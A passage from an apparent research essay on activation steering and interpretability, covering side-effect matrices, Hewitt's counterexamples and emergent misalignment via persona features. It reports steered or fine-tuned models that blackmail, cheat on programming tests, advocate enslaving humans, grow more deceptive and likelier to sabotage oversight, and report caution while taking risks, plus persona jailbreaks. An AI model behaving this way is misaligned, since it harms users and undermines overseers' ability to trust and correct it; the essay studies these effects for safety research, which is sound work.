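They conclude that steering works well on dispositions the model already has, and poorly where the behaviour requires specific knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, because one fixed vector has to represent many separate facts. But their experiment on strengths gives a different ranking, in which recognisable types and writing habits scored highest, while personality traits and undesirable behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both analyses.

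Steering also produced less relevant and less coherent answers than prompting did. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. A steered model can thus score high for extraversion with answers that barely address the question.

Across the 50 behaviours Bas and Novak tested, the distance between examples with and without the behaviour did not predict how well a vector steered. The correlation was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero, though they had expected vectors to steer better when the examples were further apart. Using more examples to compute the vector did help. For a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples could be applied at greater strengths before the quality of the text collapsed. This is what we would expect if averaging over more examples removes more of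 what is peculiar to each prompt.

A feature's description is also an unreliable guide to its effect. In a May 2026 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers assembled ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. One prompt asked for the colour of a sapphire, and the three features in its group all looked related to blue. The researchers selected the groups for this pattern, so the study doesn't show how common such groups are.

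A failure to steer is correspondingly hard to interpret. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, the wrong strength or the wrong one of several similar features. Bas and Novak cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who tried every layer and many strengths and still could not steer some behaviours. For some concepts, adding the vector made the behaviour less likely. Results like these are better evidence against premise 3 than a failure at a single setting, but they apply only to the vector tested, and a different method might have found a better one for the same behaviour.

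### Whether a direction has one meaning

Hewitt constructed two counterexamples, using ordinary language models, to the assumption that adding more of a vector produces more of the same feature, which is how researchers usually interpret a sweep of strengths. In the first, one vector steers for four different tasks, one of which is to write replies with a negative tone. Adding the vector at one strength makes the model perform only the first task, adding it at another strength makes it perform only the second, and so on. In the second, one vector steers for one task and another vector for a second task, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

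Hewitt did not extract these vectors from examples of a concept. He used gradient descent to adjust the vectors until the desired replies became likely, with a penalty that limits how far the model's predictions move from their usual values. That such vectors exist is less mysterious than it sounds, because the layers after the intervention are not linear. Suppose that adding the first vector sets a quantity x to 1, adding the second sets y to 1, and a later layer has three neurons:

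A = max(0, x − 2y)

B = max(0, y − 2x)

C = max(0, x + y − 1.5)

| Vector added | x | y | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If each neuron triggers a different task, adding both vectors produces the third task instead of either of the first two. Similarly, neurons with different thresholds can together respond to different strengths along a single direction.

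A direction can keep the same meaning even when adding more of it changes the behaviour, just as temperature is a single quantity although water freezes at one temperature and boils at another. When more of the "angry" vector shifted the model from blackmail to public exposure, the model still seemed to be getting angrier, and rage can explain why it gave up its leverage. Hewitt's four tasks, by contrast, have no such common quantity.

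One objection is that the vectors are unnatural. A search through all possible vectors may find some that have strange effects but are unlike anything the model produces, and a difference of means or an SAE feature might behave better. Hewitt sees no reason to regard differences of means or SAE features as more natural. He argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and harm the text less. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

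Steering performance seems to me like weak evidence about naturalness, since a vector optimised for steering should steer well whether or not the model ever uses it.

A more useful criterion is whether the steered activation stays within the range that the model produces without intervention. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested did not meet this criterion because they had to be many times longer than the natural difference. Another criterion is whether a vector's natural activity predicts the effect of adding it. The emotion vectors did well on this in the preference experiment, where the correlations measured without steering matched the effects of steering.

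Hewitt also grants that some directions may be truly linear. His experiments don't show how often an ordinary steering vector changes its meaning, because he set out to find vectors that do. They show that a vector that works at one strength may behave differently at another strength or in combination with a second vector, so both cases have to be tested.

### Neurons as steering vectors

One candidate for a natural steering vector is the vector that the network itself adds whenever a neuron is active. Ignoring a constant term, the output of an MLP layer is

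MLP(x) = Σ_i a_i(x) w_i

where a_i(x) is the activation of neuron i and w_i is a fixed vector belonging to that neuron. Each term has the same form as αv in the steering formula, except that the context determines the strength. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a context-gated steering vector.

Researchers selected neurons in open models using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and estimates of what each neuron's vector contributes to the output. This requires no labelled examples or additional training. Steering with these neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained methods. A direction the model already uses can therefore be enough to change its behaviour, though adding the vector everywhere bypasses the gate that normally controls when the neuron is active.

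Neurons also provide some evidence on whether directions have one meaning. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron contributes the name "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

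This is encouraging for steering at natural strengths, but it doesn't contradict Hewitt, because a neuron whose vector meant one thing at low strength and another at high strength would still contribute only one concept at a time.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, make a similar case for neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, arguing that they are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Their colleague Nick Cammarata estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). In the same article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could act differently when another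 neuron is also active. Hewitt's pair of vectors is an artificial example of this, since their sum steers for a task that neither steers for alone.

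## How far one steered feature reaches into other behaviours

When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the "desperate" vector, it became more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on programming tests. This is some evidence for premise 4 of the argument, that the change extends across different situations and behaviours. But two behaviours are too few to show how widely the change extends, and researchers who test only behaviours that seem related to a feature can't find out what else changed.

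Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, drew up a fixed list of 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, writing unit tests, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. The list covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They steered three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) towards and away from one behaviour at a time and measured the *side effects*, meaning changes in all the other behaviours.

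### From judged scores to one cell of a matrix

For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. They steered only with directions that reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for, which left 52 directions for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still measured side effects on all 67 behaviours.

They tested every direction on six kinds of prompt, with 16 prompts of each kind: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and requests that might be harmful. They needed this variety because some behaviours, such as writing unit tests, would not come up in a reply to an upset user. For each prompt they sampled four replies at each of five evenly spaced steering strengths, from negative to positive, within a range where the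 text stayed coherent. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 replies per steered model.

The results form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill the cell for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j, the researchers fit a straight line to j's scores against the steering strength, separately for each prompt, and average the slopes over all P prompts:

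M_ij = (1/P) Σ_p slope_ijp

To express the result in points on the judge's scale, they multiply it by the width w_i of the range of strengths for behaviour i:

Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

Suppose that they steer towards initiative and measure empathy. These invented scores are averages over the four replies at each strength, for three prompts:

| Prompt | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
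| Complaint about a refund | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Bug in a program | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Request for a short story | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.11 |

Because the strengths average zero, each slope is the sum of strength times score, divided by the sum of the squared strengths. For the complaint, this is (−3.6 − 1.9 + 0 + 2.2 + 5.0) / 10 = 0.17. The average slope is 0.10 and the range is 4 units wide, so the cell is 0.40, the rise in empathy points from the strongest subtraction to the strongest addition. The strongest addition raises empathy by about half as much compared with no steering.

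To test whether the average slope differs from zero, the researchers then divide it by its standard error. Here the result is 2.3, which is too small to be convincing with three prompts. With the same average and spread over all 96 prompts, it would be about 13. Because they test thousands of cells, they also apply a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant cells below 5 per cent.

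Each cell in the matrix averages over all six kinds of prompt, so a modest shift on every kind and a large shift on coding problems alone can produce the same number. The matrix therefore measures breadth across behaviours much better than breadth across situations. The researchers also looked at how effects varied between kinds of prompt, but on Gemma-3-4B this variation replicated poorly between the two halves of the data.

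### How many behaviours change

Depending on the model, steering one behaviour significantly affected 33 to 50 per cent of the others on average, or about 22 to 33 behaviours. The number varied widely with the behaviour steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, so many of these changes would be hard to notice in a single reply. If we count only effects larger than half a point, each steered behaviour has on average between 1.5 and 7.4 side effects instead of 22 to 33. Some effects were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to clearly explain its policies raised its initiative by 1.09 points. The counts may also leave out some small side effects, because the experiment could not reliably detect effects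 below about 0.1 points.

These scores depend heavily on one judge. On a subset of replies, they correlated closely with scores from a second judge from another model family (rank correlation 0.93), but two language models can make the same mistake about what counts as empathy or initiative. As a human check on 15 behaviours, one of the researchers corrected ratings drafted by a language model, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's ranking met the agreed standard on only four of these behaviours. The number of side effects is probably a better guide to how much the text changes than to whether each named behaviour has changed.

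### The elaboration pattern

A single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. It is a scale that runs from brief, punchy answers to ones that include unrequested next steps, give examples and build up explanations gradually. Steering many different behaviours moves the model along this scale.

If there were no other pattern, every cell would be a product of two numbers:

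M_ij = a_i b_j

Here a_i is how much steering behaviour i makes the model elaborate, and b_j is how much behaviour j's score rises when the model elaborates. Two lists of numbers, one for the steered behaviours and one for the measured behaviours, would then determine the whole matrix. The real matrix is more complex, but Ong and colleagues estimate that it has only about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled its cells.

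The pattern does not seem to arise because the judge scores many of the 67 behaviours as nearly the same thing. If that were the cause, the same pattern should dominate the scores of unsteered replies, but the largest pattern there accounts for only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance. How much a direction lengthened the replies predicted its place in the pattern, with a correlation of 0.93 or more. This could mean that the judge gives longer replies higher scores whatever they contain, but the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted the scores for the judge's usual response to length. A longer reply often contains an extra example or suggestion, so the judge may be scoring a real change in content.

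### Why similar directions don't have similar effects

In these models, the similarity between two steering directions only weakly predicted side effects. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several refinements explained at most 23 per cent.

Side effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of pairs where both were significant. No measure of similarity can predict both effects in such a pair, because the similarity of behaviour A to behaviour B is the same number as the similarity of B to A. If steering A changes B by +0.3 and steering B changes A by −0.5, the best single prediction for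 both is −0.1, which is wrong by 0.4 each time.

The elaboration pattern alone could produce this reversal. Steering towards thoroughness might lengthen replies, which would leave more room for expressions of doubt. But steering towards disclosing uncertainty might produce short replies such as "I don't know", which would be less thorough. In the formula, a_i and b_i can have opposite signs for the same behaviour.

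But asymmetry can't be the whole reason for the poor predictions, because at least 74 per cent of the mutually significant pairs had matching signs. Similarity also failed at the simpler task of predicting effects on refusal, which matters for safety. Directions closer to the refusal direction did not tend to increase refusal more. So even if a steering direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, a developer can't conclude that steering with it will leave refusal intact.

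Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, also found asymmetric effects in experiments on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They mostly compared kinds of refusal, such as refusing requests for pirated material and for scams, and they removed two directions at a time instead of adding one. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the directions for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual and violent requests, while the reverse effects were small. Overlap between the directions again did not reliably predict the size of an effect, although it was a better predictor in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

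### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method avoids the symmetry by representing the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour differently. The steered behaviour i has its steering direction v_i. The measured behaviour j has a linear probe r_j, trained to predict the judge's score from activations a few layers later. A matrix W, fitted to ordinary activations, estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear at the later one. The forecast is

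M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers and W leaves it unchanged. Let v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.3, 1). Steering A should change B by v_A · r_B = 0.3, and steering B should change A by v_B · r_A = −0.5. No similarity measure could predict both effects.

The researchers trained the probes and W on at most 2,039 unsteered replies per model. They tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured side effects they had withheld. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the predicted sign was correct in 68, 78 and 71 per cent of cases on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been correct in 50 to 58 per cent.

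Plain cosine similarity also predicts signs fairly well. Among its own largest predictions, it got 66, 75 and 67 per cent of signs right, which was not statistically distinguishable from the new method's accuracy. A symmetric measure can do fairly well at this task because most pairs have matching signs. The new method has two clearer advantages. It is better at ordering the side effects of a new direction, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured order, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine. It also covers behaviours for which no steering direction works.

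Even so, most of the error came from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and applied the probes to the measured change in activations, the predictions were hardly better on two of the three models. Steering often changes a behaviour through different features from those that reveal it in ordinary text, a gap that also appeared in the probing studies.

The size of a side effect depends much more on which behaviour the researchers measure than on which one they steer. The measured behaviour alone explains 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in size, while the steered behaviour explains 5 to 15 per cent. Some behaviours change under almost any steering, so a change in one of them is weak evidence about the steered feature.

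Steering may hardly change some traits because the model already shows them strongly. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered two open models towards 53 traits. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness and pursuing goals, were already strong and barely increased. Exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy increased most. A trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, and Zeng and colleagues did not subtract the steering vectors to see how far such traits could fall.

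### Three readings of breadth

If steering one feature changes 30 behaviours, the feature could be part of the basis of a single disposition that shows up in all of them. Steering could also have changed the model's style in a way that affects nearly everything it writes, or disturbed the network so much that many behaviours changed haphazardly. Only the first explanation supports inferring a disposition from the feature.

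The evidence against general disturbance is fairly good. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That control covered just six cells and one random seed. But Sharma and colleagues also found, in three models, that removing random directions had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than removing the chosen ones. General disturbance would also be unlikely to produce a matrix with so few dimensions.

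Random directions can also change a model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured rate of social events in a model's stories by 6.6 percentage points at a high strength and by 7.8 points at twice that strength. The directions chosen to affect social events had much larger effects.

Side effects on safety are also more often harmful than beneficial. *SteeringSafety* (2025) counts 990 changes in qualities that steering was not meant to affect, of which 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The harmful changes made up 84 per cent of the sum of squared changes, so they also tended to be larger. This imbalance might indicate disturbance, since damage to a trained model should usually make it worse. But targeted changes could produce the same imbalance if training had already brought many of these qualities near their best values.

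The elaboration pattern dominates the matrix, so a change of style explains much of the breadth. Similar side effects also appear without any intervention on activations. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told three models to adopt a style, such as concise or polite, and had a judge compare each reply with one written without the instruction. The judge found the concise reply more expert in only 25.6 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no effect. When they added a steering vector for expertise to a Llama model to restore the lost expertise, the steered replies were judged more expert than the neutral ones in 66 per cent of comparisons, but more concise in only 37 per cent, down from 81 without the vector. More of one quality seems to leave less room in the reply for the other.

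The elaboration pattern, a change of style, explains only part of the matrix. In 43 to 50 per cent of the significant effects, more than half of the effect came from something else, and at least 80 per cent kept their sign when the researchers subtracted the pattern. Safety behaviours on the Gemma models depended on the pattern less than most. The remaining effects could reflect dispositions that each influence several behaviours. But the researchers found no other pattern stable enough to identify, so the matrix does not show which behaviours would belong together.

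Sharma and colleagues' results look more like the effect of a single, general disposition to refuse. Removing the directions for one kind of refusal changed the model's choice between refusing and complying nearly as much for the other kinds as for its own. In Llama-3-8B, the average change in log probability was 3.71 for the other kinds and 4.06 for its own. However, the researchers found the directions by comparing instructions to refuse against instructions to comply, and measured the effect by the probabilities the model gave to the words "COMPLY" and "REFUSE". The directions may have had broad effects only because they influence the choice between these two words.

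A better test for flattery would begin with two lists of behaviours, written before any steering. The first would contain behaviours that a disposition to flatter should affect, such as praise for bad poems, agreement with false claims and enthusiasm for weak business plans. The second would contain behaviours it should barely affect, such as how many examples the model gives or whether it writes unit tests. If steering the feature changed both lists equally, the feature would be a poor candidate for part of the basis of flattery, however many behaviours it affected. Researchers would also have to compare its effects with those of other directions, since some behaviours change when almost any direction is steered. They would then have to remove the part of the effect that comes from elaboration.

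### What a model reports and what it does

Even a coherent set of changes may be limited to what the model says about itself. People sometimes assess a model's traits with a personality questionnaire, which is easy to do but assumes that the same disposition underlies the model's answers and its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues could test this assumption in their study of risk-taking because they applied each steering vector both when the model answered questionnaires and when it did tasks in separate conversations.

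The four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over when each could bring a gain or a loss. In the other, it chose how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. One questionnaire contained direct questions about willingness to take risks, and the other covered general personality. The researchers read the answers from the probabilities of the possible answer tokens.

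Researchers computed steering vectors from four kinds of material. For each vector, they measured the difference between adding and subtracting it, then divided this by the standard deviation of the same difference for random directions. They counted a ratio above 3.5 as an effect. The table gives the medians.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a task | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
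| The model's own choices in a task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The steering vectors from descriptions and personality profiles affected self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but affected behaviour in none of 40. For example, a model steered to describe itself as a risk-taker did not take more risks. Stronger steering did not change this.

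Vectors computed from the model's own choices changed behaviour in every combination but hardly affected self-report. A vector computed from one task kept only 7 per cent of its effect on the other, although both involve pursuing a reward at the risk of losing it. These vectors may represent something about when to turn over more cards, rather than a general willingness to take risks.

Only the vectors from instructions affected both behaviour and self-report, partly because of the instructions' wording. One instruction was "Flip as many cards as possible", so its vector could simply push the model towards large numbers. When the researchers removed directions for quantities, answer formats and similar cues, 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained, which was no longer distinguishable from the effect of random directions.

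Walsh and Barkett failed to change a model's wagers, which fits this pattern because they also derived their steering direction from descriptions, not from the model's own choices.

Kocielnik and colleagues could also make reports and behaviour diverge. They combined a vector B that changes behaviour with a vector S that changes self-report:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS, rescaled to length one

Here β sets the share of S, and s is +1 or −1. With s = +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved in the same direction in 91 per cent of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model, so the researchers could make a model report more caution while taking more risk.

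These results are strong evidence against inferring a trait from how steering changes a model's self-report. They are weaker evidence about unsteered models, where a questionnaire might still predict behaviour if training had shaped both in the same way. They also cover only one trait and single decisions. The same difference between what a model says and what it does could affect the cross-effect matrix, whose scores come from single replies. A model that suggests more next steps in a reply is scored as showing more initiative, but it may not take more of those steps when working as an agent.

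## How training ties features to lasting dispositions

Premise 5 of the argument is that the trained model is stably inclined to activate the feature, without a researcher adding it. The feature needn't stay active for long. Suppose that a model activates a flattery feature for three tokens whenever a user shares a poem, and that this is enough to set the tone of the reply. Each activation is over almost at once, but the weights will produce another the next time someone shares a poem, so the feature belongs to a lasting disposition. To measure the inclination, researchers can average the feature's strength over a family of texts C:

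A(f, C) = average over x in C of (1/T) Σ_t a_f(x_t)

Here a_f(x_t) is the strength of feature f at token t of text x, and T is the number of tokens in the text.

Training can raise this average without creating a new feature or changing the effect of an existing one. In an invented network, a feature for villainous speech has the strength

a = max(0, 4V + kS − 1)

where V is 1 if the text calls for a villain and 0 otherwise, S is 1 during the assistant's turn and 0 otherwise, and k is a weight. Fine-tuning raises k from 0 to 3.

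| Text | V | S | Before (k = 0) | After (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Villain's speech in a novel | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Assistant answers a question about cars | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Assistant plays a villain | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Villains in novels activate the feature, and later layers respond to it, as before. But the assistant now answers questions about cars with the villain feature partly active, and will do so in every conversation until someone changes the weight again.

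### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have studied this kind of change in *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

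In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that emergent misalignment does not require training on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested the copies on 44 prompts about other matters, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A reply counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

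The model became broadly misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Bad examples appear to do more than undo a model's safety training. A version of GPT-4o that had no training in refusing harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree after training on such examples, and it had not been generally malicious beforehand.

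The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own answers, and a second model rewarded the wrong ones. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a worked example, but misalignment still appeared in many of the fields. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that training draws on a representation the model already has. The original o3-mini's written reasoning often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. The misaligned versions' reasoning sometimes mentioned another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona.

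### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used *model diffing*, which compares the same internal quantities before and after training. They began with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features, trained on middle-layer activations for ordinary pre-training text. They then took these steps:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and computed every feature's average strength in each.
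2. They ranked the features by how much the average had risen across nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of replies coherent.
4. They subtracted each of the ten in the misaligned models, to see whether the misalignment declined.
5. They interpreted the ten features by looking at the texts that activate them most.

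Adding the features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the *toxic persona* feature, was usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

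Among the models the researchers examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, even when measured on a single prompt. When they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health answers, or 75 per cent of the code answers, were bad. The feature was already substantially more active at 5 per cent bad answers, when the misalignment score was still zero.

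Another model, trained to cheat on programming problems, scored zero on the 44 prompts even though the toxic persona feature had become more active. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature had therefore indicated a disposition that the main behavioural test missed, and predictions of this kind would make internal measurements useful.

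Many of the ten features seem to encode a property of a long stretch of text, and they activate on tokens with no obvious connection to that property. The emotion vectors, by contrast, track what matters at the current point in the text.

The features also affect different behaviours. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misaligned behaviours. "Misalignment" here seems to cover several dispositions, and each feature is at most part of the basis for some of them.

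One behavioural difference between the fine-tuned models does correspond to a difference in their features. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and the feature for sarcasm in fiction, which was best at producing such answers, was also more active in them. This comparison used only one training run for each set of examples.

### Why narrow training might activate a persona

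Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pre-training, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make such advice more likely.

A simplified calculation shows why this could reduce the training loss. Suppose that a model enacts a malicious persona with probability q and its usual one otherwise, and that each answer is either good or bad. The malicious persona gives bad answers half the time, and the usual one gives them once in a thousand times. The probability of a bad answer is then

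P = 0.5q + 0.001(1 − q)

and training on bad answers minimises −log P. If q is 0.01, P is about 0.006 and the loss is 5.1. Raising q to 0.9 increases P to about 0.45 and reduces the loss to 0.8. It also makes the model more likely to do everything else that the malicious persona does.

A model could reduce the loss just as well by learning to give bad advice only about cars, so the calculation doesn't explain why training so often has broader effects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minegishi and colleagues explain the effect by superposition, without invoking personas. Training data causes more misalignment if its features lie geometrically close to toxic ones. Strengthening a feature may then partly strengthen its neighbours, whether or not they belong to a single character.

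If misalignment depends on something like q, training on a few good answers might be enough to reduce it everywhere. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its replies were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent.

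However, some misaligned behaviours did not fully return to their original levels, and the copy corrected with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The health advice mostly reversed the broad disposition but left more of the narrow one. The results also imply that a disposition can last through any number of conversations and still be easy to change by training.

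Narrow bad examples in the prompt can make a model broadly misaligned without any fine-tuning, according to work by Afonin and colleagues (2026) that Vetter and colleagues cite. The effect lasts only as long as the conversation, but the weights did not change, so the capacity for broadly misaligned behaviour must already have been in them.

### Persona features in four open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search for persona features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used a more careful comparison than the one between a model before and after fine-tuning. Any fine-tuning on medical questions will make medical features more active, whether the answers are good or bad. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on the same field, one with good answers and one with subtly harmful ones. In the notation above, the difference they measured was

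Δ_f = A(f, C) in the harmful copy − A(f, C) in the good copy

where C was the same set of 44 prompts. Changes that came only from the subject matter should largely cancel.

Most of the 200 features whose activation increased most had no apparent connection with misalignment, and concerned things such as conversation structure or particular tokens. But in all four models, the 200 also included features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active.

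The researchers selected about 30 features per model, mostly by their descriptions, and steered the well-behaved models with them. They tested misalignment on eight open-ended questions, with 30 replies to each. They considered only steering strengths at which no more than 10 per cent of replies were incoherent. The table compares the most effective feature in each model with fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal and security examples.

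| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate with steering | Rates after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

A control with random features makes these results more convincing. In three of the models, the researchers steered with 50 features chosen at random from those that had risen most. The highest misalignment rate for each of these features averaged no more than 0.2 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected features. The averages for the selected features are low because about four-fifths of them had no such effect.

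The main finding about GPT-4o, that single features can cause and suppress broad misalignment, therefore holds in other models too. But in the replication, how much a feature's activation had risen did not predict how much misalignment the feature caused when added. In Qwen, no single feature produced as much misalignment as fine-tuning did. The most effective features also did not all represent an evil character. Of the three strongest in Gemma 2, one made the model say it wished to be worshipped, another made it state strict rules about how men and women should behave, and the third made it produce rhetoric about mobilising the masses.

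Other groups have looked for such directions without sparse autoencoders. Chen and colleagues (2025), for example, studied *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits. Vetter and colleagues cite this and other such studies as evidence that the linear representations of emergent misalignment converge across fine-tuning domains. We would expect this convergence if the fine-tuned copies start from the same model and all use a direction that the model already had. Convergence alone doesn't show that the direction causes the behaviour, because different causes could produce the same sign of misalignment.

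### What stories about villains teach a model

If the features exist before fine-tuning, the model must have acquired them in pre-training. To find out what kind of text they correspond to, Vetter and colleagues ran one million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. The models' training data is not public, so the documents show only what sort of text might have produced the features.

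The highest-ranking documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and political blog posts. The sarcasm features responded to mocking text on many subjects, so some of the features correspond to a manner of writing rather than to harmful content.

The researchers then used the documents to test whether training that makes a feature more active also makes the model misaligned. For each of the 23 features, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 documents that activated that feature most. The feature became more active in 21 cases, and in eight of those it ranked among the 200 most amplified features. Training on these documents did not reliably produce misalignment. For three features, the researchers also turned documents into answers to matching questions and cleaned up the text. Among the models trained on these answers, the highest misalignment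 rate was 4.6 per cent, and that model answered incoherently 32 per cent of the time.

New question-and-answer pairs that another language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, were more effective. They raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4 per cent, and slightly under 10 per cent of its replies were incoherent. Pairs based on one model's features also worked on the other Gemma model. When the researchers generated pairs from randomly chosen documents instead, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 4.0 per cent. The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but so did the way the pairs were written.

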